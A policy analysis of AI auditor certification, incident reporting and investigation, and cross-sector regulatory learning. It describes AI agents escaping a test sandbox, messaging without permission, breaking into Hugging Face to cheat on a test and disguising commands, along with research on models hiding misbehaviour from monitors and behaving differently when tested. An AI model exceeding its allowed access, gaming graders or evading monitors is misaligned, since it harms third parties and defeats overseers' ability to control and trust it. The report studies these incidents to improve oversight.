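SB 813 creates a title, "independent verification organization", for auditors that California's Government Operations Agency judges competent. The agency must consider their staff, methods and independence, and write procedures for suspending any that mislead it or become too close to a client. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary, meaning that no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

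Legislators weakened the bill considerably. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an early version would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing over harm from its AI proved otherwise. That would have created strong demand for certificates, and for lenient certifiers in particular. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

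In August 2026, amendments also removed a proposed state commission and a requirement for the state to develop minimum safety standards. California will therefore assess auditors' competence without having its own minimum standard for the systems they examine. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed both cuts but still considered a state scheme premature.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they sell or carry out an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. However, registration involves no examination. A firm provides its contact details, a description of up to 500 words, any certificates it holds and an account of its procedures. The law requires the firm's staff to collectively have the necessary skills, but the agency would probably learn of any gaps only after a complaint.

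AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules. Auditors may not examine systems they helped to build, and a firm may not assign someone who had an important role in the work under audit during the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that would also have banned auditors from joining the client for a year afterwards. The final law does not include that ban, so auditors may apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

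One of the law's better provisions requires the auditor to list, in its report to the client, what it did not assess and any serious gaps in its access. The law does not require anyone to publish the report, so a hospital using the client's model may never see the list.

Virginia has not yet chosen a system. According to the Transparency Coalition, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how an existing or new state agency should license AI auditors.

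### Why Britain wants to start with people

To improve the quality of AI assurance, the UK government considered certifying individuals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It concluded that certifying individuals had the greatest potential in the near term. Assurance firms were struggling to find people who combined technical, legal and management skills, and many trained their own staff because the available courses were expensive or impractical. A recognised certificate would help newcomers enter the field and help firms show clients that their staff were competent.

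Even so, the government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body. It planned to set up a consortium that would first work out what skills auditors need. As the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains, professionalising an occupation usually includes training or certification, but can also involve a code of conduct, a membership body and standard practices.

The government postponed the other two options, process certification and accreditation. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive, and the certificate may discourage a firm from updating its methods. Accreditation requires criteria to assess firms against, but AI assurance services vary so much that general requirements would be difficult to write, and the relevant standards were still few and narrow. UKAS is developing accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems, which could show that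 a certifier knows how to examine a company's procedures, but not that the certifier can get round a model's safeguards.

The British order makes sense if the main problem is a lack of skill. It does less to address conflicts of interest, since official certificates did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed a way round the shortage of standards. The UK institute would help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI for sensitive uses, especially in critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would assess firms against those requirements. Government departments could then choose suppliers from a list, and the firms on it could use the recognition to win private clients.

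This would be a sensible division of work, because the institute knows how to test models and UKAS knows how to assess organisations. It could also reduce the conflict of interest. If a government department hired the evaluator to check a system it wanted to buy, the evaluator would not need to please the developer to keep the contract. The developer would still have to give the evaluator access, though the department could make that a condition of the purchase. Private audits that developers arrange themselves would not change.

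### What an institute could do for auditors

**Competence tests.** An institute could test whether a firm can do the work instead of relying on the firm's own description. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. An institute could weaken a safeguard in a copy of an open-weight model, or train the copy to misbehave in rare circumstances, and give each applicant three weeks to find the fault. It would need new faults every time, since firms would soon share the old ones. The test would show only whether a firm can find a fault, not whether it would tell a paying client about it.

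**Shared tools** would make it cheaper to start an audit firm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, could become the industry standard. Auditors could then repeat each other's work more easily. But an error in the software could affect every audit at once, so at least some checks should use other tools.

An institute could also provide **secure facilities**. The UK government found that companies often hesitate to share information with auditors because they fear exposing trade secrets. A five-person audit firm can hardly afford a site that a frontier developer would trust with an unreleased model. If several firms worked in one government facility, a developer would need to approve only that facility's security. The institute would have to keep the developer from watching the tests and each auditor from seeing the secrets of other auditors'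 clients.

**Repeat checks** might be the most valuable task. If six developers each had a $1 million audit every year, repeating a fifth of the work would cost roughly $1.2 million, or about an eighth of the US centre's budget, assuming costs are proportional to the amount of work. Developers would have to keep the version the auditor tested until the checks were finished, since a different result from a newer version would prove little.

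An institute that relies on voluntary access also has a conflict of interest, even though no developer pays it. If it embarrasses a company by exposing a poor audit, the company may withhold its next model. Repeat checks therefore need a legal basis, or at least a contract that the developer cannot cancel after a bad result.

### Cost, scarce experts and new firms

Supervision can be expensive even when it involves little testing. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, mainly to build and run the registration and complaints system. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 100 firms split a bill of $5 million a year equally, each would pay $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small laboratory might not.

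Singapore has avoided this problem because the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* charges firms nothing to apply or become accredited. Taxpayers or other funders must cover the cost, but a free scheme is less likely to keep out new firms.

People disagree about how scarce the experts are. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, describes a supply of qualified people as essential to robust evaluation and cites a "substantial gap" between demand and supply. A commentary in Fortune (2026) counters that groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of the expertise. It argues that the field instead lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

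Both may be right, because the existing groups could probably audit six companies but not every firm that builds a product on those companies' models. The Fortune commentary acknowledges that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build it. Strict independence rules, such as a five-year ban on auditing a former employer, would therefore exclude many of the people who know where a company's problems are likely to be. This is a good argument for a shorter ban like California's.

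High entry requirements can also protect established firms. The UK government cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. It says approval takes six months to a year on average and the expense has put off many firms. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns against making accreditation requirements so high that they stifle competition. New firms may bring better testing methods, which matters more in AI than in a settled field such as accounting.

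California's AB 1405 gives licensed accountants an advantage by letting them satisfy its rules on independence and reporting largely by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplicate rules, but experience with company accounts does not prepare accountants to test an AI model for dangerous knowledge of biology.

An accreditor could instead approve firms for particular tasks. A three-person firm good at breaking safeguards could qualify for that work alone, without employing accountants or running a secure data centre. A clearinghouse could then send it to a developer alongside a larger firm that examined the developer's records.

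## Collecting and investigating reports of AI incidents

Audits and certificates mostly catch problems that somebody thought to look for, but incident reports can also reveal unexpected ones because they start from something that has already gone wrong. California already requires AI developers to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will too from January 2027.

### From a nurse's report to a fix

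In the hospital example, a nurse noticed that the AI assistant had left a penicillin allergy out of a summary. Her discovery protects patients elsewhere only if several things happen:

1. She detects the error by comparing the summary with the patient's record.
2. She reports it to a body outside the hospital, giving the date and the version of the assistant.
3. Staff there triage the report, which means deciding how urgent it is and whether it resembles others.
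4. Investigators look for the cause, which could be the model, the supplier's instructions or the link to the hospital's records.
5. They write a finding that other users can act on.
6. Someone who knows who the other users are warns them.
7. When the supplier announces a fix, someone tests whether it works.

Triage needs agreed criteria. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents involving AI agents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and how hard it tried to hide this. The missing allergy would score close to zero on both scales, yet it could kill someone. A body that takes reports about every kind of AI would also need to consider how bad the harm could be and how many people use the system.

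Checking that a fix has worked is harder for AI than for most products. A developer may penalise bad behaviour in training whenever a monitor catches it. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, either because the system has stopped misbehaving or because it now misbehaves in ways the monitor misses. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that such penalties can favour concealment, especially on tasks that the system estimates it is unlikely to solve honestly.

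Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs. A monitor gave low scores for deception in 119 of them, but in 75 of those, the model's code had a pass rate more than 10 percentage points higher on the visible tests than on the full set. This shows that a monitor's low score is poor evidence of a fix, though it does not prove deliberate cheating. Whoever checks a fix needs a test that the developer did not use in training.

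Reports of serious harm and reports of near misses need different rules. Serious harm usually leaves a victim who can complain, so a law can require companies to report it and punish those that don't. A near miss may leave no trace outside the organisation where it happened, so the authorities may hear about it only if someone there is willing to tell them. This is why aviation promises confidentiality to people who report near misses.

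### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack.

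The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff open an incident over trouble in an internal system; the leaders in charge do not know about the messages |
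| 8 July | Tests have resumed, and agents start exchanging messages again |
| 9–13 July | Agents get into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and then into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report, and Wijk and colleagues publish theirs |

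The team's observation in late May was a near miss, and the cycle broke down at the second step. If the observation had reached the people handling the July incident, they might not have restarted the tests so quickly.

The victim, Hugging Face, also raised the alarm. It went to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). It later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. A small charity or a local clinic could hardly have reconstructed an attack in such detail.

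People disagreed from the start about the cause of the Hugging Face hack. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked, and so had not "gone rogue". Wijk and colleagues found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway.

A harmful act does not by itself show why a model did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found innocent explanations. By contrast, Anthropic began with an innocent explanation. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had got into real organisations' systems during tests, and it mainly blamed operational failures, saying that the models had apparently believed the targets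 were simulated. According to Brinsa, Anthropic withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after finding a fourth incident, because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

Two careful investigations of the same incident can disagree. In October, Anthropic and the UK institute published separate analyses of an attack that Mythos 5 attempted during one of the institute's tests. Brinsa reports that in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time and newer models did so at most 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic doubted that the newer models' better behaviour was due to their knowing they were in a test. The institute thought the cause remained unclear, because the newer models also mention being tested far more often than Mythos 5 does.

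### Accident investigation kept apart from blame

In aviation, the people who investigate accidents do not punish anyone. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, accidents are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA, the aviation regulator, as freely as it criticises a manufacturer.

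The NTSB can compel people to produce documents and testify. The airline and the manufacturer send experts to help establish the facts, but the NTSB directs the work, keeps their lawyers and insurers out, and writes the conclusions itself. American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so courts must use other evidence to decide who was at fault.

The NTSB has about 400 staff and also covers railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It has issued more than 15,000 safety recommendations since 1967. They are not binding, although the secretary of transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

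The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had none of this legal backing. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with METR and Redwood Research, which supplied the investigators. The investigation did not cover the events of May, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it withheld some context about how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and noted in the report where important information was missing.

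Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model also made up about 5 per cent of the attackers, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that the model misled them. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

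An investigator with the NTSB's powers would have started in May and asked who saw the messages, whom they told and why the tests resumed. It could have demanded internal emails on these points. It could also have combined OpenAI's records with those of Hugging Face and Modal's customer to establish the full extent of the damage.

Such an investigator might have settled whether two statements about the evidence are compatible. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Hochberg notes that OpenAI says the tampering it found never reached the records used for grading and monitoring. Both may be true, but an outsider would need the original logs to be sure.

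In an article reported by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena call for a federal body modeled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. As far as they know, everyone who examined the break-in did so with OpenAI's consent.

The voluntary investigation was at least fast. Wijk and colleagues published five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation. By then an AI developer would have replaced the model. An investigator of AI incidents would therefore have to publish interim findings within weeks, as the NTSB does with its preliminary reports, and correct them later if necessary.

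### How aviation learns about near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but did not alert other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can file reports. NASA has received more than two million, and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

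NASA removes reporters' names and returns the identifying part of the form to them, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who files a report within 10 days of breaking a rule also normally escapes a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. This applies only if the violation was unintentional and was the pilot's first in five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

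At least two analysts read each report. If they see a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can deal with it, such as the FAA, a manufacturer or an airport. It also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, and a public database of anonymised reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. Because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show how common a problem is.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

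The scheme works because people gain something by reporting, the organisation that collects the reports cannot punish them, and the FAA can order changes when an alert proves serious. Hundreds of thousands of people hold American pilot certificates, so removing the name from a report usually hides who filed it.

AI meets few of these conditions. AI researchers hold no licence that a regulator could suspend, so a promise not to suspend it would not protect them. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and requires internal reporting channels, according to McGuireWoods (2025). These protections help, but employees also need an outside body that can lawfully receive technical secrets.

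Anonymity would also be difficult, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A report about hundreds of agents sharing messages during a hacking test would identify the developer even without its name. The collector could share such a report with other developers' security teams immediately, and later publish a general version that combines it with similar cases.

Investigators of AI incidents also can't count on having reliable records. Airliners must carry crash-resistant flight recorders, but no comparable general rule specifies which logs AI developers must keep or for how long. The agents at OpenAI even experimented with altering their own records. AI is better suited to reporting than aviation in one respect, because thousands of products may run on the same model and one good report could help all their users.

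METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But unless a neutral body collects the reports, each company would still keep the log of its own mistakes.

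### What the law requires now

Most current duties cover serious harm and leave out near misses.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 |
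| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Yearly report by the office |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish reports |
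| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models. Developers that sign it agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems will have little effect until the delayed rules for those systems start to apply, from December 2027. Medical devices will mostly stay under their own reporting rules.

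A Californian report need only give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Hochberg would add how long the developer took to detect the problem and trace its source, what it changed, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the fix. Those details would let officials compare developers and check their repairs. Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

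The definition of a critical safety incident is the larger problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three types. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, and so does loss of control of a model. The third type is harm from a catastrophic risk, which California Assembly staff describe as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face appears not to qualify as any of the three.

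The statute's fourth type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did tamper with records, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not monitoring, so it is uncertain whether California's law required a report of the best-known AI incident of the year.

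The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes during internal research. The nurse's discovery would not count as a serious incident either, because she noticed the missing allergy before it harmed anyone.

### Penalties and silence

Developers may object that the more a government punishes incidents, the less it will hear about them. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that after the break-in, Senator Josh Hawley asked why AI companies should not pay for any damage they cause. A non-profit group had sued OpenAI the day before the hearing. A company that expects lawsuits will want its lawyers to read every incident report first.

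Simple arithmetic supports the objection. A company that cares only about money will report an incident when reporting costs it less, in penalties and lost business, than the cost of being caught hiding the incident multiplied by the probability of being caught. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the state had a 1 in 10 chance of discovering a hidden incident, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000 per violation, and many companies would pay more than that to avoid bad publicity.

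Hochberg's model of AI systems in training gives a similar result. A larger fine makes hidden cheating more attractive relative to open cheating, and deters hidden cheating only if the monitor is good enough at catching it. His model does not cover companies, but they face very similar incentives.

One argument against voluntary disclosure is that companies disclose selectively. Hochberg writes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks that the company's agents had taken over a little-known German wiki forum before the press revealed it. Senator Andy Kim warned at the hearing that policymakers do not know how many such incidents there are, because many may never become public.

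Public databases cannot make up for this. For example, the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is an AI-generated entry that combines the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and is based on press coverage. An incident that no journalist hears about would not appear in such a record.

Experience in medicine suggests that reporting can coexist with tough enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the American medicines regulator's accountability as strong for AI medical devices, partly because it collects reports of harm and can order recalls. However, Hochberg cites a 2000 review estimating that 50 to 96 per cent of adverse events in medicine went unreported.

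The two arguments are compatible if the law punishes failing to report an incident more heavily than the incident itself. A developer that reported serious harm on time would still have to compensate victims but would avoid the separate penalty for hiding the incident. For near misses, the regulator would promise not to use the report against the company or the employee who filed it. Lawmakers could also raise *p* by rewarding whistleblowers and letting auditors compare a company's internal incident log with the reports it filed.

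### Where an institute fits

An institute without enforcement powers is well placed to collect reports of near misses, as NASA was, because it cannot punish those who report them. The UK institute cannot fine anyone, and it has staff who can understand a report about a frontier model. The EU's AI Office would be a poor choice because it can fine the developers who would be reporting to it.

The institute could not by itself fully protect people who report incidents. In aviation, the FAA makes the promise not to punish, so regulators and prosecutors would have to make a similar promise about AI reports. The institute would also need a legal exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and a rule that reporting to it does not breach an employee's contract.

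An institute could advise the body that receives mandatory reports. In California, that is the state's emergency office, which usually deals with fires and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the decisions the state still has to make. The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 also allows California to accept reporting under an equivalent federal standard, which can be a guidance document. The US centre could help write one, which would spare developers from filing similar reports in several states.

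Institutes can also reproduce an incident and test the fix, as the UK institute did when it recreated the Mythos 5 attack in simulations. This work is expensive. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Doing the same once would take 4 per cent of the US centre's annual budget.

A separate body with the power to compel evidence should investigate the worst incidents. An institute that depends on developers for early access has a reason to be lenient with them, and it may have contributed to the incident. For example, the UK institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 the internet access it used in its attempted attack, so someone else should have investigated that incident.

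## Passing lessons between the sectors that use AI

A hospital's triage tool, a bank's customer-service agent and a power company's maintenance software may all run on the same model, but each industry's regulator hears only about problems in its own industry. If a flaw in the model caused problems in all three, each regulator might blame only the company that supplied the tool.

The UK's Regulatory Innovation Office, which helps regulators deal with new technology, acknowledges that one AI application can have users in several regulators' fields. In meetings about AI agents with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four British regulators, companies raised a related worry that heavy reliance on a few model providers could cause failures (DRCF, 2026).

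### One fault, from a clinic to a bank

TORTUS is a British tool that drafts clinical notes from medical consultations. Speech-recognition software transcribes the consultation, a language model turns the transcript into a note, and the clinician checks the result. TORTUS AI, the company that makes the tool, tested it in a programme run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medicines regulator. The company's account appears in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

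The model sometimes added statements that nobody had made. One draft included "no known chemical or asbestos exposure at work", but nothing in the transcript supported this. A doctor who relied on that note might not consider asbestos as a cause of lung disease. Another draft included advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given.

TORTUS AI split each note into short passages and compared them with the transcript. It then used a second model, GPT-5.2, to assess whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. A note was flagged if it contained even one passage that could. In real consultations, GPT-5.2 flagged 39 per cent of notes with the company's two safeguards off and 20 per cent with both on. With both off, an average of 2.9 per cent of the passages in each note were flagged.

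These figures probably overstate the danger. In simulated consultations without safeguards, 2.1 per cent of passages lacked support and GPT-5.2 rated 2.2 per cent as risky, so it apparently treated almost every unsupported passage as a risk. A clinician might have dismissed many of them. The regulator concluded from another product in the programme that an AI judge is not enough by itself, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

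A bank could easily have the same problem. If its advisers used a similar tool to write up calls with mortgage customers, the tool might add that a customer has no other debts, or that the adviser explained the risk of losing the house. The bank could then lend to someone who cannot repay, or rely in a dispute on a warning that nobody gave.

Before the bank could learn from the clinic, someone would have to do four things:

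1. Record the fault. The record should give the model and version, the task, the safeguards in use, how often the fault appeared and who judged it. In its description of the product, TORTUS AI does not name the model that writes the notes, so a bank could not tell whether its own tool used the same one.
2. Remove confidential details, such as the patient's words, the clinic's name and the design of the safeguards. The remaining description could be short: when a conversation skips a routine question, the model may fill in the usual answer.
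3. Retest it in the new setting. A team could script mortgage calls in which the adviser forgets to ask about debts, run several models on them, and have lending specialists check the notes.
4. Send the result to the banks, with the versions tested, the method and something practical to do, such as comparing a sample of notes with the call recordings.

The published case study helps with the retest because it includes the instructions that TORTUS AI gave to GPT-5.2. A bank could replace the questions about diagnoses and prescriptions with questions about debts and financial advice.

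In Britain, the MHRA could do the first two steps, the AI Security Institute has the skills for the third, and the financial regulator could do the fourth. But no body is responsible for following a fault through all four.

### When a lesson carries over

If regulators forwarded every finding to every industry, recipients would soon stop reading them. A lesson is most likely to transfer when the new sector uses the same model or component, the fault has the same cause, and the users and consequences are similar.

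TORTUS AI found that the model adds statements nobody made, and that lesson passes this test. Its lesson about a filter meant to block manipulative instructions that users type into the tool does not. In simulations where the company added such an instruction to every consultation, the filter cut the share of flagged notes from 56 to 42 per cent. In real consultations, it had no significant effect on the rate of risky passages, probably because clinicians rarely try to manipulate their own software.

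| | The model invents statements | The filter makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same model or component | Yes, if the bank also uses a language model to summarise conversations | Yes, if the bank uses a similar filter |
| Same cause | Probably, since bank calls also skip routine questions | No, since some people will try to manipulate a bank's agent |
| Similar users | Yes, busy professionals who check a draft | No, since a bank's agent also deals with fraudsters |
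| Similar consequences | Yes, a bad decision based on a false record | No, a successful attack could cost customers their savings |

The bank should therefore look for invented statements in its notes, but the clinics' small benefit from their filter is not a good reason for the bank to remove its own. TORTUS AI itself concluded that the filter was most valuable against deliberate misuse.

Other cases are easier. The MHRA found that AI for examining tissue samples can be sensitive to how a laboratory stains its slides and which scanner it uses. A bank can ignore these details because it doesn't examine tissue.

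Some lessons are mainly about people, and these depend less on whether both sectors use the same model. Participants in the MHRA's workshops expected clinicians to check drafts less carefully as the tool proved reliable, and mortgage advisers might well do the same. This was an opinion, not a measured result, so a bank should monitor how long its advisers spend checking notes before it relies on their checks.

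If only some of the answers match, a regulator can still pass on the finding as something to test. It should call the finding a warning only when it has good reason to think the same fault occurs in the new sector.

### What the existing channels have produced

The AI Airlock, the programme that tested TORTUS, is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies and a regulator examine how existing rules apply to new products. The pilot produced four case studies, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, received 51 applications and covered seven products.

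One of the seven was Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that summarises patients' records for discharge, much like the assistant in the hospital example. NHS England drew up a plan for changes to the tool, including a switch to a new underlying model. Under the plan, a change can go ahead only if the new version passes every check on the same measurements used to monitor the tool in daily use, such as how often it invents or omits facts. A bank or power company could use the same method when its supplier changes models.

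The Airlock has produced useful lessons, but mostly for people in health care. Its expert committee includes the NHS, the health service's inspectors and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection. The MHRA's description of the committee mentions no financial or energy regulator. An independent evaluation found that participants were satisfied with the programme and most often wanted clearer guidance based on its findings.

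The ICO also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the regulators of competition, finance and communications, so it could bring a finding from the Airlock to the financial regulator. The DRCF has no medicines or energy regulator among its members.

In April 2024 the DRCF opened a year-long trial of a free advice service for companies whose products fell under at least two of its members. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) gives the results. Thirty companies applied, nine got full answers and eleven got partial help. The service cost £1,269,248 including set-up, or about £63,000 for each company it helped.

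The DRCF aimed to answer within eight weeks, but full answers took between 93 and 169 days, partly because every regulator involved had to approve the text, and each had its own procedure and appetite for risk. A warning about a faulty model would need to go out much faster.

The service also published eight anonymised case studies, which DRCF (2025) says explain how existing rules apply to new products. Their subjects include how defects in third-party software affect a firm's resilience. The case studies help companies understand the law, but they do not report faults that regulators found in AI systems.

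A DRCF group on auditing AI comes closer to passing lessons between sectors. Regulators use it to share their experience of auditing AI systems at the companies they oversee. DRCF (2026) describes a session in November 2025 on each regulator's legal powers and another in March 2026 on using those powers to get information from companies. Later sessions were to cover practical tests across sectors. The group is open to regulators outside the DRCF, so the MHRA could join. The announcement gives no example of a fault that one regulator found and another then looked for.

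A wider body, the UK Regulators Network, includes regulators of industries such as energy and water. Its *Annual Delivery Plan* (2026) makes the use and regulation of AI a key topic for many of its groups in 2026–27, but discussing AI is still well short of having a procedure for sharing faults.

Japan has designed its arrangement to work across sectors. Japan AISI (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five other public organisations that take part in its work, covering health, transport, farming, defence and industry. The list omits the Financial Services Agency, so even here lessons from health care might not easily reach banks.

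Japan AISI's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a working group under the institute that has sector groups for health care and robotics, and shared groups for problems common to all sectors, such as data quality and conformity assessment. The health-care group could, for example, report a fault in a test dataset to the data quality group, which could then warn the robotics group.

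The health-care group started with discharge summaries. The risks it lists in Japan AISI's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) include invented diagnoses and missing allergies. By April 2026 the group had produced a guide to evaluating such systems, according to press coverage listed by JaDHA (2026), an alliance of digital health companies that worked on the guide. Ubie, a health technology company, leads the group. The companies bring practical knowledge, but they are also helping to write the tests for their own products.

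Japan AISI planned to try the guide at several medical institutions and build shared testing facilities for different sectors in the 2026 and 2027 financial years. Its July 2026 overview gives no results from either project.

The American effort is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 NIST began work on a profile for critical infrastructure, which will adapt its general framework for managing AI risks to services such as power and water. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) say the profile will help operators explain their requirements to AI developers and will reconcile definitions that differ between sectors. Common definitions would make faults easier to compare. They ask for examples and advice but report no findings, and they do not propose a way to share fault reports.

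The UK institute's work with the **National Cyber Security Centre** (NCSC) has the widest potential audience, because the centre advises organisations in every industry. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists two joint pieces of work. One, from September 2025, explores whether methods for disclosing software vulnerabilities would suit weaknesses in AI safeguards. The other, from 2026, is about how defenders can use advanced AI against attackers.

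This channel suits a jailbreak that works on many products. It suits the mortgage tool less well, because an invented statement about debts is not a security flaw. The summaries of the two pieces describe methods and advice, and neither mentions a specific fault that passed from one industry to another.

### Should an institute serve sector regulators?

The British research organisation Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that the UK's AI safety institute should work closely with sector regulators and help them test AI products where people use them. The organisation had spoken to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation or on safety in other industries.

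It argued that testing models was not enough, partly because developers can game the tests and because products change after testing. Its most basic reason was that safety depends on the setting. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and why, but someone testing a general-purpose model does not know whether it will be used in a clinic or a bank.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute and the regulators to develop tests for particular uses. It suggested starting with AI tools that the government itself was piloting. It also wanted Parliament to give the institute and regulators the power to demand access to models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. It said industry might have to pay fees or levies, because established safety regimes typically cost more than £100 million a year.

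TORTUS AI's filter worked in simulations but did little in clinics, which supports the argument about settings. The result does not show that an AI safety institute has to run such tests, because a company and a medicines regulator ran this one.

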